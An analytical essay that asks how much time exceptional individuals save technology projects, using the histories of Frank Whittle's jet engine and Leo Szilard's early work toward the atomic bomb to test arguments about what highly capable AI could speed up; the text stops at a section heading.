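# What exceptional individuals add to technology projects: insight, calculation, persistence, advocacy and management

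## Five kinds of contribution and how time saved is judged

Histories of technology often credit one person with bringing a decisive invention forward by months or years, as with Frank Whittle and the jet engine or Leo Szilard and the American atomic bomb. Such credit depends both on what the person did and on how much later the technology would have arrived without them, but writers tend to argue only for the first and assume the second.

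Historians have reasons to separate the two. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) now have one as well, because a common argument about very capable machines starts from what brilliant individuals achieved.

### Five contributions, and standing

*Insight* is a new idea that makes a project possible or shows that it is much easier than people believed. Biologists have known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s. Dario Amodei points out in *Machines of Loving Grace* that it took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could serve as a general tool for editing genes.

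*Calculation throughput* is how much well-defined computation a person, group or machine completes in a given time. Computation is well-defined when somebody has already decided what to compute. A graduate student who fits the same statistical model to four hundred data sets over a summer makes the same kind of contribution as a computer cluster that does it overnight, only more slowly.

*Persistence* means continuing to develop an idea while people with money and authority decline to support it. Amodei cites mRNA vaccines as one of many discoveries delayed for years because other scientists did not support them. *Advocacy* means persuading people with authority or money to commit to a project, as when the head of a laboratory persuades a foundation to pay for a new microscope. *Project management* means choosing people, dividing and ordering the work, settling disputes and obtaining resources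 so that the parts are ready at the same time. In a small laboratory, this may mean ordering reagents early enough that nobody has to wait for them.

*Standing* is the reputation, office, legal authority and access that make others act on what someone says. It produces nothing until its owner uses it, usually for advocacy or management, so it is not a sixth contribution. But it can greatly affect how far the same work gets. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, measured this effect with a finance manuscript by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known young researcher. The study randomly assigned 3,299 potential reviewers to versions that differed in which author's name, if any, they showed. When only Smith's name appeared, 23% of the reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 48% when no name appeared and 65% when only Inoua's did. The manuscript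 was the same each time, so its quality cannot explain the gap.

*Influences on Innovation* (Roberts, 1981), an earlier review of research on how new products come about, named five roles: idea generators; entrepreneurs or "product champions", who push for an idea's adoption; programme managers; "gatekeepers", who carry information in from outside; and sponsors, senior people who use their standing to find junior colleagues the resources to carry on. It also reported that in two large laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 49% of scientists and engineers said they had had ideas with commercial implications outside their laboratory's main field. Only 33% of those had taken any action, or about one in six of the whole staff. They were judging their own ideas, and perhaps many of the neglected ones deserved neglect, but it still seems unlikely that insight is the only scarce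 ingredient.

Academic publishers use a finer division. NISO's *CRediT role descriptors* is a standard list of 14 roles for recording who did what on a paper. It has separate entries for conceptualization, formal analysis, funding acquisition, project administration and supervision, which correspond fairly well to insight, calculation, advocacy and management. It has no entry for persistence, which makes sense because publishers apply the list to finished papers and never see ideas that their authors abandoned for lack of support.

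### Why forecasts about AI need the split

In an essay of October 2024, Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asks what an AI system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields would do for science. He proposes that people make a habit of asking "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" He compares intelligence, meaning a general ability to solve problems by reasoning, learning, planning and creativity, to pilots in an air force, which gains little from more of them once it has run out of planes. Intelligence is likewise limited by the speed of experiments, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and human habits, and the laws of physics. He asks about timescale because some of these limits eventually give way. A clever biologist cannot make a mouse age faster this year, but over a decade might invent a test that needs no mouse. Jones (2025),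 in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, has since turned the question into a formal model of bottlenecks, which are necessary steps that limit the speed of the whole however fast the other steps become.

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines a civilization of copies of Steve Jobs, Marie Curie, John von Neumann and some of the world's best workers and programmers, running at 10,000 times human speed. It argues that such a civilization would notice it was mostly waiting for experimental results and would find ways to wait less. That may well be right, and the argument does not strictly need the famous names. But they make it somewhat more persuasive, and the people named made very different contributions. Jobs ran a company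 and sold its products to the public, while Curie spent years on heavy chemical labour to isolate radium. If either of them sped anything up, raw intelligence is only one possible reason.

Amodei goes further in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He asks the reader to picture 50 million people, each much more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist, and lists relationship building and statecraft, along with research, as things they could work on. But a statesman's achievements depend partly on holding office.

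Amodei's argument that biology would benefit from more intelligence has the same problem. He observes that a tiny number of researchers make most of the major discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and takes this as a sign of skill. The pattern is some evidence of skill, but one would also expect it if a first success brings a laboratory, money and kinder reviewers. He adds that many discoveries came years late for lack of support. That delay reflects a shortage of advocacy and persistence, or of sensible funders, and a cleverer inventor might have waited just as long. His CRISPR example is much better evidence, because there the idea itself does seem to have been missing.

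Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) makes a related criticism of people who forecast nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a couple of years of automated AI research. It argues that they assume the main bottleneck is a shortage of extremely able workers, and that they rarely work out how hard any particular technology would be to build.

*Intelligence per mind* is how capable one thinker is, as distinct from how many thinkers there are or how fast they run. Amodei separates these when he describes millions of AI copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) does so when it describes a workforce that becomes "larger, smarter, and faster". OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per day,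 and a day of a researcher's work corresponds to roughly 500,000 tokens, so the paper estimates that the company could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This calculation estimates only the number of researchers and assumes that each AI system already matches an expert.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats AI labour as an addition to the supply of skilled researchers, with diminishing returns when more of them work in parallel. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to the standard growth model, in which enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. The model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models, and Tadepalli finds this implausible. Chan and colleagues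 likewise allow that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius, and note that extra researchers don't help with problems that have to be solved in sequence. The Radford example rests on intuition rather than measurement, and it doesn't identify which of Radford's contributions the students would be unable to supply.

### Estimating a date that never happened

*Time saved* is how much later a project would have finished without the person. Archives record when the project did finish, but the date without the person has to be argued for, and the argument is always somewhat shaky. In *A bomb without Einstein?*, Wellerstein (2014) warns that history is a chaotic system in which nobody can change one variable and know the result, but he still makes an instructive attempt as a thought experiment.

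Wellerstein concludes that the atomic bomb might well have arrived at about the same time without Albert Einstein, whose two apparent contributions were the equation E=mc² and his 1939 letter to President Roosevelt. Physicists can calculate the energy released when a uranium nucleus splits from the electrical repulsion between its two halves, without relativity, and the experiments that led to fission grew out of research on radioactivity that Einstein had little to do with. Roosevelt had already heard about fission from others before he received the letter, and the committee he set up had failed by early 1941 to convince the government's scientific administrators that a bomb was worth building. Einstein's insights were among the greatest in physics, but on this estimate he saved the project almost no time. Time saved can even be negative. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the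 Atomic Bomb*, includes among the project's most influential people Lyman Briggs, who led that slow committee and kept an important British report from American scientists for five months.

Four kinds of evidence help to establish the missing date. For an insight, the most useful is how soon other people found the same idea. Ord reports that after news of fission broke in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each realised independently, within about a week, that a chain reaction might be possible. Removing any one of them would have delayed the idea by days. An idea can also be weeks away from several people after everyone has missed it for four years. Laboratories had been splitting uranium since 1934 without understanding what they saw, yet Wellerstein quotes the physicist Ernest Lawrence, who thought that an American would have found fission within weeks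 if the German discoverers had kept quiet. Rediscovery dates are most informative when the second finder had not heard of the first discovery.

Comparing rival programmes is one way to judge the other contributions. All five major powers of the Second World War tried to build an atomic bomb, which Ord calls something of a natural experiment. In April 1942, three months before the Americans, German physicists showed that a reactor could produce more neutrons than it absorbed. After the war, Werner Heisenberg recognised that the physicists could have used this result to argue for a much larger programme, but had not done so. This looks like a lack of advocacy, but Germany had also driven out many of its best scientists, and its prototype reactor suffered an accident. The five countries differed in too many ways for the comparison to isolate one person's effect.

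A documented stall that one act ended comes closer to isolating an individual's effect, because the country, the staff and the physics stay the same. Ord's example is the American programme before and after Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain in 1941 to ask why nobody had answered the British report. The weakness is that records show how long a stall had lasted, but not how much longer it would have gone on before somebody else ended it.

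The last kind of evidence is what happened when a person left or a new one arrived. This evidence is much better when the budget stays the same. Ord regards the appointment of Leslie Groves, the administrator who took over the American programme, as a major turning point. But Groves arrived along with political commitment and a great deal of money. The programme spent $1.8 billion in its last three years, compared with $15 million in the three before, so a mediocre administrator would also have looked like an improvement.

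### Why the credits do not add up

Even if all four kinds of evidence agreed and we knew exactly how much time each person saved, it would be a mistake to add the figures together. For example, a project might have two necessary steps, A and B, which run in parallel and each take 24 months with their leader or 36 without. The project ends when the slower step ends, so with both leaders it takes 24 months. Without A's leader it would take 36, so that leader saved 12 months, and the same is true of B's leader. But if both leaders were missing, the project would still take 36 months, because the two delays would overlap. Adding the separate savings gives 24 months, although the two leaders together saved only 12.

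Now add a third necessary step that takes 40 months whatever anyone does. The project takes 40 months with both leaders, with one, or with neither, and their credits fall to nothing although they work exactly as well as before. Other arrangements give other answers:

| Arrangement of A and B | Months with both leaders | Without one | Without both | Sum of separate credits | Time saved jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
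| Both needed, in parallel | 24 | 36 | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| Both needed, plus a 40-month step | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Both needed, one after the other | 48 | 60 | 72 | 24 | 24 |
| Either one is enough | 24 | 24 | 36 | 0 | 12 |

Leaders' separate credits for time saved add up correctly only when their steps follow one another. When either of two steps would be enough, each leader looks dispensable because the other is there, so the separate credits are too low.

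Estimating the time saved requires a map of the project, and Ord drew one for the atomic bomb. In his diagram, the project needs every box in a vertical stack but only one box in a horizontal row. At the top level, the bomb needed the basic concepts (fission and the chain reaction), major political commitment, and bomb development. Bomb development needed either a uranium-235 bomb or a plutonium bomb. The uranium route needed a way to separate isotopes, for which there were several candidates, and the plutonium route needed a reactor that used graphite or heavy water. Ord also graded each box by difficulty, based on how long it took and how many national programmes failed at it.

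An advocate who won political commitment was working on a step in the diagram that had no alternative, whereas the leader of a single separation method was working on one that did. The Americans pursued both types of bomb and, according to Ord, finished the first of each within three days of the other. If the two routes were independent, someone who only sped up one of them by a year brought the first bomb forward by at most three days. If the aim was one bomb of each type, the "or" in the diagram becomes an "and", and the same person may have saved the full year. The diagram leaves out durations and the order of the steps, so it can show which steps were necessary but not which was the bottleneck.

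Ord thinks that individuals may have shifted the date of a working bomb "by up to a year or more", and names sixteen who had large effects on the bomb's development or use. He acknowledges that such a list favours people whose actions were easy to observe and happened to matter, so it is a poor guide to how much a capable and determined person could have expected to achieve beforehand. Fame also distorts the picture. Wellerstein notes that the US government inserted copies of Einstein's letter into many early copies of its official account of the project, which made the bomb look like the decision of a well-known pacifist. Accounts of the science administrator Vannevar Bush differ too. Ord's entry has him blocking the acceleration of the American programme, while Wellerstein describes him taking control of it in late 1941 and speeding it up. They may both be right, about different years.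 The Soviet physicist Lev Landau, who thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1934, a year after Szilard, and made little of it, is not among the sixteen.

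## Frank Whittle and the jet engine

Frank Whittle (1907–1996) was a Royal Air Force (RAF) officer who applied for a patent on a jet engine in January 1930, when he was 22. The British government turned the idea down, and the RAF received its first jet fighters in May 1944. In the popular version, officials wasted most of the years in between. In *Jet Man*, a review of a recent biography, Pomeroy argues that Britain would have won the air battle of 1940 much more easily if the authorities had listened to Whittle around 1930. Historians who have worked through the official files give a different account, and at least one thinks officials were too patient with him.

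### From patent to fighter

In his October 1945 lecture *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine*, Whittle traces the idea to 1928, when he was a cadet and wrote a term thesis on the future of aircraft. The thesis discussed jet propulsion and gas turbines separately. About eighteen months later he combined them, realising that a gas turbine's exhaust could propel an aircraft without a propeller. He filed his patent on 16 January 1930. The Air Ministry, which ran the RAF, refused to take up the idea because it thought the practical difficulties of any gas turbine were too great. Several firms agreed. According to *Dr. Griffiths and Sir Frank Whittle*, a letter to the magazine of the Institution of Mechanical Engineers, the steam-turbine maker British Thomson-Houston (BTH) told him that trying out a prototype would cost £60,000. Whittle gave up hope of building the engine, though he occasionally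 worked on it on paper, and let the patent lapse by not paying the renewal fee.

Other people restarted the project. In May 1935 Rolf Dudley Williams, a friend from Whittle's cadet days, wrote to him at Cambridge, where Whittle was studying engineering at the RAF's expense. Williams and his partner, J. C. B. Tinling, had a small business selling cigarette machines. Nahum (2002), in *World War to Cold War*, a thesis on the British aircraft industry, reports that Tinling's father had told them over lunch that war was coming and that they should get into aircraft. Williams and Tinling offered to look for money in return for a quarter share each. Whittle thought they were extremely optimistic but agreed.

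They found an investment bank, O. T. Falk and Partners, and in March 1936 the group formed Power Jets with £2,000. BTH built the engine to Whittle's requirements, and it first ran on 12 April 1937. It started at once, then accelerated out of control to about half its designed speed.

*Power Jets a brief resumé* gives a month-by-month chronology of what followed. The Air Ministry signed a £5,000 contract in March 1938, after about nine months of negotiation. The turbine failed that May, and a third version of the engine began tests in October. On 30 June 1939 David Pye, the ministry's Director of Scientific Research, watched it run at 16,000 revolutions per minute and was impressed. In July the ministry agreed to buy the engine and lend it back, and ordered another that could fly. The Gloster E.28/39, a small experimental aeroplane, flew with that engine for 17 minutes on 15 May 1941. The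 Meteor, a twin-engined fighter, began to reach the RAF three years later.

Whittle's admirers usually credit him with persistence, as Coar (2002) does in *Frank Whittle*, a tribute from the US National Academy of Engineering. The credit seems fair for 1936 to 1939. In July 1937 the company was so short of cash that the bank lent it £250 to keep work going for two more weeks. Persistence describes 1930 to 1935 less well. Whittle never quite dropped the idea, but he had stopped trying to get anyone to build it, and it is unclear when he would have started again without Williams's letter. Williams and his partner in a vending machine business therefore deserve some of the credit for the time saved.

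### Why the refusal was reasonable, and what Whittle saw

In a gas turbine, a compressor squeezes incoming air, burning fuel heats it, and the hot gas expands through a turbine, which drives the compressor. Only the work left over after driving the compressor is of any use. Both machines have losses. A turbine that is 80% efficient delivers 80% of the ideal work, while a compressor that is 80% efficient needs the ideal work divided by 0.8. So, for each kilogram of air:

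net work = (turbine efficiency × ideal turbine work) − (ideal compressor work ÷ compressor efficiency)

Take an engine that compresses air fourfold, roughly the ratio Whittle aimed for, and heats it to 1,050 K before the turbine. If the air starts at 288 K (15 °C), ideal compression warms it by 140 K and takes about 141 kilojoules (kJ) per kilogram. Ideal expansion cools the hot gas by 343 K and yields about 345 kJ. (These figures treat the gas as plain air and ignore smaller losses.) An ideal engine would therefore have 204 kJ to spare. A real one has much less:

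| Conditions | Turbine delivers (kJ/kg) | Compressor takes (kJ/kg) | Left over (kJ/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air at 288 K, both machines 65% efficient | 224 | 216 | 8 |
| Air at 288 K, both 80% efficient | 276 | 176 | 100 |
| Air at 220 K (high altitude), both 65% efficient | 224 | 165 | 59 |

Whittle recalled that most people thought his compressor would do well to reach 65% efficiency. If the turbine was no better, the engine could barely keep itself running, and at about 64% it could not run at all. Hotter gas would have given more margin, but the ministry pointed out in its written reply that no existing material could stand the heat and stress in the turbine. The ministry based its refusal on ordinary arithmetic and a cautious, well-informed guess about the machinery.

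Whittle disagreed with the guess and assumed 80%, because he thought he could see where existing compressors wasted energy and how to avoid it. The difference mattered greatly, because raising both efficiencies from 65% to 80% improves each machine by less than a quarter but increases the surplus about twelvefold.

His more original point was that the usual objection was based on engines on the ground, and a gas turbine works much better in an aircraft. Air at high altitude is cold and so takes less work to compress, which is why the last row of the table shows 59 kJ instead of 8. (The air is also thin, so the engine takes in fewer kilograms per second, but a piston engine loses power with height too.) A fast aeroplane also rams air into its intake, which does part of the compression with little loss. An engine without a propeller needs its turbine only to drive the compressor, so the rest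 of the expansion can happen in a nozzle, which wastes less than a turbine.

The ram effect and the nozzle matter about as much as the cold. Whittle's first design was for an aeroplane flying at 600 miles per hour, and it assumed 90% efficiency in the final expansion. With those figures and a lossless ram effect, the surplus at high altitude rises from 59 kJ to roughly 120 kJ, even though the compressor and turbine are still only 65% efficient. This was Whittle's real insight, but he still needed a better compressor because the aeroplane had to take off from a warm runway at low speed.

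The sceptics were right about the first compressor. It performed far below expectations in 1937, and Whittle listed its poor efficiency first among the engine's defects. His unorthodox bladeless turbine nozzle also wasted energy through friction.

Alan Arnold Griffith, a scientist at the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), the government's aviation laboratory at Farnborough, had already proposed an aircraft gas turbine in 1926. He had found that compressors were inefficient because air flowed badly over their blades, and that engineers could do much better by designing each blade as a small wing. He meant his turbine to drive a propeller and did not think of using the jet for thrust, although he probably understood compressors better than anyone else in Britain.

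### Neglect or indulgence

Griffith was also one of the people the ministry asked to judge Whittle's engine. He met Whittle in 1929 and probably wrote the refusal. In October 1936 Henry Tizard, who chaired the government's Aeronautical Research Committee, had the new design sent to Griffith for a second opinion. The chronology calls Griffith's report negative, while Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry, calls it much more positive than the first, though highly critical of some features. In March 1937 a panel of Tizard's committee considered the report and recommended that the ministry take up gas turbines urgently. The ministry then authorised work at the RAE and gave Power Jets nothing. To Whittle's supporters, it looks as if Griffith judged a competitor's design and then benefited from the outcome.

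Nahum makes the best case for the opposing view, that officials supported Whittle. The ministry's letter was encouraging for a refusal. In it, officials predicted that the gas turbine "will almost certainly be developed into a successful engine" once compressors and turbines had improved, and they invited Whittle to send in more ideas. The RAF had stopped sending officers to Cambridge, but made an exception for him. After he finished his degree, it gave him another year there, which Whittle described as "really a device" to let him carry on with the engine. It then put him on a special list, on full pay. Officially he could give the company six hours a week, but he had no other duties and worked on the engine full time. The ministry was also a shareholder from the start, because Whittle held part of his stake in trust for it.

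Several officials also gave written support. Tizard wrote a letter in June 1937 that the bankers showed to investors, although he added that the engine was a gamble. A few weeks later, Pye told Power Jets that the ministry considered the scheme theoretically sound. He proposed that the ministry pay £5,000 for test results and another £5,000 to buy the engine, which the company could keep using. The ministry later halved the total.

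Judging by the spending figures, the two sides seem to be talking mostly about different years. From July 1939 the state paid for everything Power Jets did. Nahum gives the totals as £12,000 for the rest of 1939, £73,500 in 1940, £191,000 in 1941, £523,000 in 1942 and £498,000 in 1943. The sum, about £1.3 million, was more than sixty times what private investors put in, and nearly four-fifths of it came in the last two years. Before July 1939 the state's support consisted of the £5,000 contract and Whittle's salary. A junior minister told Parliament in February 1944 that government money had substantially carried the work since March 1938 (Hansard, 1944). But in June 1938 Power Jets had £1,200 left, and official secrecy was making it hard to raise more privately.

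Nahum argues that more money would not have helped much because the invention was premature. Even in 1939, he writes, the alloys, machining methods and measuring instruments were barely good enough. This is a strong objection to the claim about the air battle of 1940. The first Meteors were delivered 98 months after Power Jets was founded. At that pace, having fighters by July 1940 would have required starting in about May 1932, with the metals of the early 1930s and without a war to make the Treasury more willing to spend.

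But it is less convincing for 1937 to 1939, when Power Jets lacked more basic things, such as staff and a second engine. The company hired its first full-time employee in December 1937, eight months after the engine first ran. As late as September 1940 it owned only one complete engine, which it kept rebuilding. Building a second would not have required any advance in metallurgy. Nahum is right that the RAF had urgent uses for its money in those years, but it could have afforded another £5,000.

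### When the engine became useful

Three years passed between the first flight and the first fighters, and money was no longer the main problem. The E.28/39's engine was too weak for a fighter. In 1940 the ministry had ordered the car maker Rover to produce a larger version, the W.2, which no one had yet tested. Rover's engineers found they had to finish the design as well as manufacture it. They quietly produced a version with a simpler path for the air. Whittle's company was furious when it found out, because it regarded Rover as a manufacturer with no business redesigning anything.

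The ministry spent about £1.5 million at Rover and got almost no usable engines. Rolls-Royce took over the work around the end of 1942, and by May 1943 the engine had passed a 100-hour test at its full thrust of 1,600 pounds. Nahum concludes that officials had indulged Whittle for too long and should have handed his engine to an established manufacturer sooner. Rolls-Royce could learn from nearly three years of other people's mistakes, so it would have made slower progress in 1940. Even so, Whittle's stubbornness, which had kept Power Jets alive in 1937, probably delayed the Meteor.

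Giffard (2022), in *The development and production of turbojet aero-engines*, a thesis completed in 2011, tells the history of the jet as a history of factories. In her account, the jet engine came out of the existing engine industry, and invention, development and production are parts of one activity. Russell's *Making Jet Engines in World War II*, a review of Giffard's later book of the same name, explains her argument that designers need constant feedback from the people who make the parts, and that Power Jets cut itself off from this feedback when it tried to lead the design while other firms did the manufacturing.

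Giffard's comparison with Germany shows that what counts as a "useful" engine can vary widely. The Welland, Rolls-Royce's production version of Whittle's engine, could run for 150 hours between overhauls. Junkers' Jumo 004 needed an overhaul after 25 hours, and about a third of those built never entered service. But a Jumo took only 700 hours to make, compared with 3,000 for a piston engine and many times the Jumo's figure for a Welland. In Shells and Pebbles' *Might and Right* (2024), Giffard describes the German jets as cheap and inferior substitutes for piston engines, which the Luftwaffe adopted because they suited a war economy with widespread shortages.

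In *Thesis on the development of the jet engine*, a hostile review of Giffard's thesis, Mortimer points out that by 1945 Rolls-Royce and de Havilland, another British manufacturer, had built 745 jet engines, one-ninth of the combined output of Junkers and BMW. Two-thirds of the German engines entered service, and each ran for a sixth as long as a British engine before overhaul, so the total running time was about the same on both sides. This estimate is rough because it applies the Welland's running time to every British engine and the Jumo's to every German one. But it does suggest that the date of the first flight, over which admirers of the two inventors still argue, is rather weak evidence of when either air force had a working jet fleet.

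Giffard also thinks that historians should give the RAE more prominence and Whittle less, because later engines mostly descend from Griffith's type of compressor. Mortimer replies that Power Jets spurred the RAE to build a gas turbine at all. IMechE's *Readers letters* printed the reply that the RAE had begun research on Griffith's type in 1926, before Whittle had written anything on the subject. Both replies are probably correct. Griffith had a theory in 1926, but the RAE got authority and an industrial partner, Metropolitan-Vickers, only in 1937, after the committee had devoted a meeting to Whittle's engine. If so, Whittle sped up the development of a competing engine whose designers thought his was the wrong kind.

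Other firms gained even more from Whittle. De Havilland began work in early 1941 with full access to Power Jets' data, and its engines powered the Meteor's first flight in March 1943. General Electric received one of Whittle's engines in October 1941, and an American jet flew with General Electric's version twelve months later. These experienced manufacturers were much faster than Power Jets, as Giffard would expect, but they started with an engine that already worked.

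### Hans von Ohain

Hans von Ohain, a physicist at the University of Göttingen, had the same idea as Whittle and much less difficulty developing it. Koos (2002), in *Die Entwicklung des ersten flugfähigen Strahltriebwerks der Welt*, reconstructs the project from company papers. Von Ohain began theoretical work in 1933 and paid for a model, which a car mechanic named Max Hahn built in a local garage. On 3 March 1936 his professor, Robert Pohl, recommended him to the aircraft manufacturer Ernst Heinkel. Two weeks later von Ohain presented his plans to the company, and by mid-April he was working there. Heinkel's firm paid for everything. The first jet aeroplane, the He 178, flew on 27 August 1939, nearly 21 months before Whittle's.

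Koos shows that von Ohain's first engine ran in late February or early March 1937, before Whittle's. Heinkel's memoirs mistakenly put the run in September, five months after Whittle's. Von Ohain's engine was a demonstration model that burned hydrogen, which is far easier to burn steadily than the liquid fuel Whittle used.

The two projects can be divided at the same points:

| Stage | Whittle | Von Ohain |
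|---|---|---|
| First work or patent to a company's backing | 74 months | about 3 years |
| Backing to first run | 13 months | 10 to 11 months |
| First run to the start of a flight engine | 27 months | 2 to 3 months |
| Start of the flight engine to first flight | 22 months | 27 months |
| Backing to first flight, in total | 62 months | 40 months |

Von Ohain went from backing to flight 22 months faster than Whittle, and the difference in the third row is larger than that. As soon as Heinkel had seen the hydrogen model work, he wanted an engine that could fly. Whittle waited until July 1939 for an order for one, then finished it in less time than von Ohain had taken.

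How much time Whittle's insight saved depends partly on whether von Ohain owed anything to him. Mortimer notes that Whittle's patent became public in April 1931 and reached the Berlin patent office that August. He suspects that von Ohain's professors gossiped about it, but has no document showing that they did. In *Hans J. P. von Ohain*, another National Academy of Engineering tribute, Sears (2002) states that the two inventors knew nothing of each other when their engines first ran.

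If that is correct, a second person had the idea about three years after Whittle. Others were close behind. Herbert Wagner began work on a jet engine at Junkers in 1936, and in the United States an engineer named Pavlecka proposed one to his employer, Douglas. British officials were not alone in misjudging the idea, since Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost* relates that engineers at the manufacturer Pratt & Whitney and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought Pavlecka's engine would not work, and would have no use if it did.

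By the test of rediscovery, Whittle did not bring forward the world's first jet flight, because von Ohain's engine flew first, but he probably brought forward Britain's, at a guess by two or three years. Nahum supposes that, without Whittle, intelligence reports about German jets in 1942 would have set off a crash programme based on the RAE's compressor. The engine that the RAE and Metropolitan-Vickers built flew in November 1943, 30 months after Whittle's. With priority for money and staff, it would have flown sooner, but it might also have started later, because Whittle's proposal prompted the programme that built it. Nahum suggests that without the war the jet would have come ten or fifteen years later, probably from America.

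### Would a cleverer Whittle have been faster?

Access to money may explain more of the 22 months than standing does, since neither man had much standing in 1936. Von Ohain, who was 24, relied on Pohl's reputation, as Whittle later relied on Tizard's. Pohl's letter went to Heinkel, who owned his company and could commit it to a new engine in an afternoon. Tizard's letter helped a bank ask other people for money, and most of them did not provide any. Von Ohain had chosen Heinkel partly because he expected the established engine makers to be unenthusiastic.

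Shortage of money also changed how Power Jets worked. Whittle had planned to test a compressor, add a combustion chamber, and then test a turbine before building a complete engine. He decided that this would be slow and expensive, so he built the whole engine at once. Its faults then appeared together and interfered with each other. For example, bad airflow from the compressor spoiled the combustion, and the team saw how bad it was only when flames showed through a small hole drilled in the casing. BTH, whose factory they were using, limited the engine to 12,000 revolutions per minute for safety, so higher speeds had to wait for a new site.

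Still, some of the 27 months went into engineering that Whittle would have needed to do anyway. Von Ohain avoided the worst of the combustion problem by starting with hydrogen and then vaporising the fuel in advance, while Whittle's team struggled with combustion until October 1940. The He 178's flight was a marginal demonstration, according to Nahum, whereas the British trials went strikingly well. Lacking a backer like Heinkel perhaps accounted for a year of the gap, and 22 months is about the most anyone could reasonably attribute to it.

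A cleverer Whittle might have saved some of the engineering time by rejecting the bladeless nozzle on paper or predicting the compressor's performance more accurately. He might also have thought of the burner, devised by Isaac Lubbock of the oil company Shell, that finally solved the combustion problems.

It is hard to see how a better argument would have shortened Whittle's wait for money before 1936. His physical argument was already correct in 1930. The officials doubted that anyone could build a compressor as efficient as he assumed. To convince them, he had to build one and measure it, and that required the money they were refusing him. A better argument might have won over one more official, but Griffith's case suggests otherwise. Griffith had a deeper theory of compressors, a senior post at the government's own laboratory and a voice on the committee that advised the ministry about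 engines. He published his theory inside the RAE in 1926, and eleven years later he still had no engine. When Metropolitan-Vickers began to build one, Tizard complained that the company was making slow progress because "there was no real drive behind it".

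## Szilard, Frisch, Peierls and Oliphant before the Manhattan Project

Leo Szilard (1898–1964), a Hungarian physicist who left Berlin soon after Hitler took power, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. The American government did not decide to look seriously into building an atomic bomb until October 1941. Governments spent very little on the idea during those eight years, so its progress depended mostly on the people who had ideas and the people who could get officials to listen, who were rarely the same.

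### Szilard's five-year lead

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to use atomic energy with the means then available was "talking moonshine". He had good reasons, as *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) explains. Laboratories had just begun to break up light nuclei by firing protons at them. Each broken nucleus released a lot of energy, but protons and nuclei both carry a positive charge and repel each other, so nearly all the protons missed. Firing the protons used far more energy than the reactions released. Einstein was just as doubtful and compared the method to shooting in the dark at scarce birds, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010).

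Szilard saw that a nuclear reaction might sustain itself without a machine to supply the particles. Neutrons, which the British physicist James Chadwick had discovered in 1932, carry no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element released two neutrons each time it absorbed one, the reaction would supply its own neutrons and could double at every step. Ord notes that a useful release of energy means multiplying a single nuclear event by more than 10²⁰. Seventy doublings are enough to pass that number.

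Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction, and his experiments did not find one. He applied for a patent in 1934 and gave it to the British Admiralty in 1936 so that it would stay secret. Ord concludes that the patent had very little effect. It played no part when British officials took up the subject in 1939, and nobody else could read it.

The discovery of fission showed that uranium was the element Szilard wanted. He had been more than five years ahead of Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer, but they then needed only about a week to catch up. Szilard had expected Fermi and Joliot-Curie to do so and meant to ask them to keep quiet, but a bad cold delayed him.

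Nobody could use the chain reaction without fission, so Szilard's early idea could save time only if it helped somebody find fission sooner, which it might have done. In 1934 the German chemist Ida Noddack suggested in print that uranium nuclei were breaking apart, but she offered no proof and the paper had little influence. Her suggestion and Szilard's idea together contained most of what excited physicists in January 1939. If Szilard had published, other laboratories would have had a reason to check every element for extra neutrons, and one of them might have discovered fission in uranium. That laboratory might have been German, which is the kind of outcome Szilard feared.

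Szilard's head start did leave him readier than anyone else to act. Byers (2002) relates in *Fermi and Szilard* that Szilard persuaded Fermi, who was busy with other work, to start experiments on uranium immediately. This may not have saved much time, though. Nagamiya (2026) reports in *The Atomic Bomb* that Herbert Anderson, a younger physicist at Columbia University, began preliminary experiments as soon as word of fission leaked out.

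Szilard's less famous idea about how to arrange uranium in a reactor probably mattered more. In July 1939 he and Fermi separately realised that the obvious arrangement was inefficient, and a few days later Szilard found the best one. German physicists did not try it until February 1945. Soviet physicists found it only after their spies reported in 1943 that the Americans and British were building reactors that the Soviet physicists had thought impossible. Judging by how long others took to find it, the idea saved years, at least for anyone not working with Fermi.

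Szilard also spent much of 1939 and 1940 trying to keep physicists from publishing. Joliot-Curie's team refused, and its articles appeared in March and April 1939. By the end of April the *New York Times* had run a story about fission explosions and the German war office had a secret project. Fermi did hold back his measurements of graphite, which a reactor can use to slow neutrons down. German physicists mismeasured graphite and had to rely on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Szilard's efforts at secrecy did not bring the American bomb any closer, but they may have slowed the German programme. Ord points out, though, that Soviet physicists published correct figures for graphite in 1940 and the Germans do not seem to have noticed.

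Badash and colleagues find that the possibility of an atomic bomb was "common knowledge" in 1939, but that most nuclear physicists thought it too distant to worry about and expected the next generation to build it, if anyone did. Szilard could not prove them wrong because neither he nor anyone else had an estimate of how much uranium a bomb would take.

### A letter with Einstein's name on it

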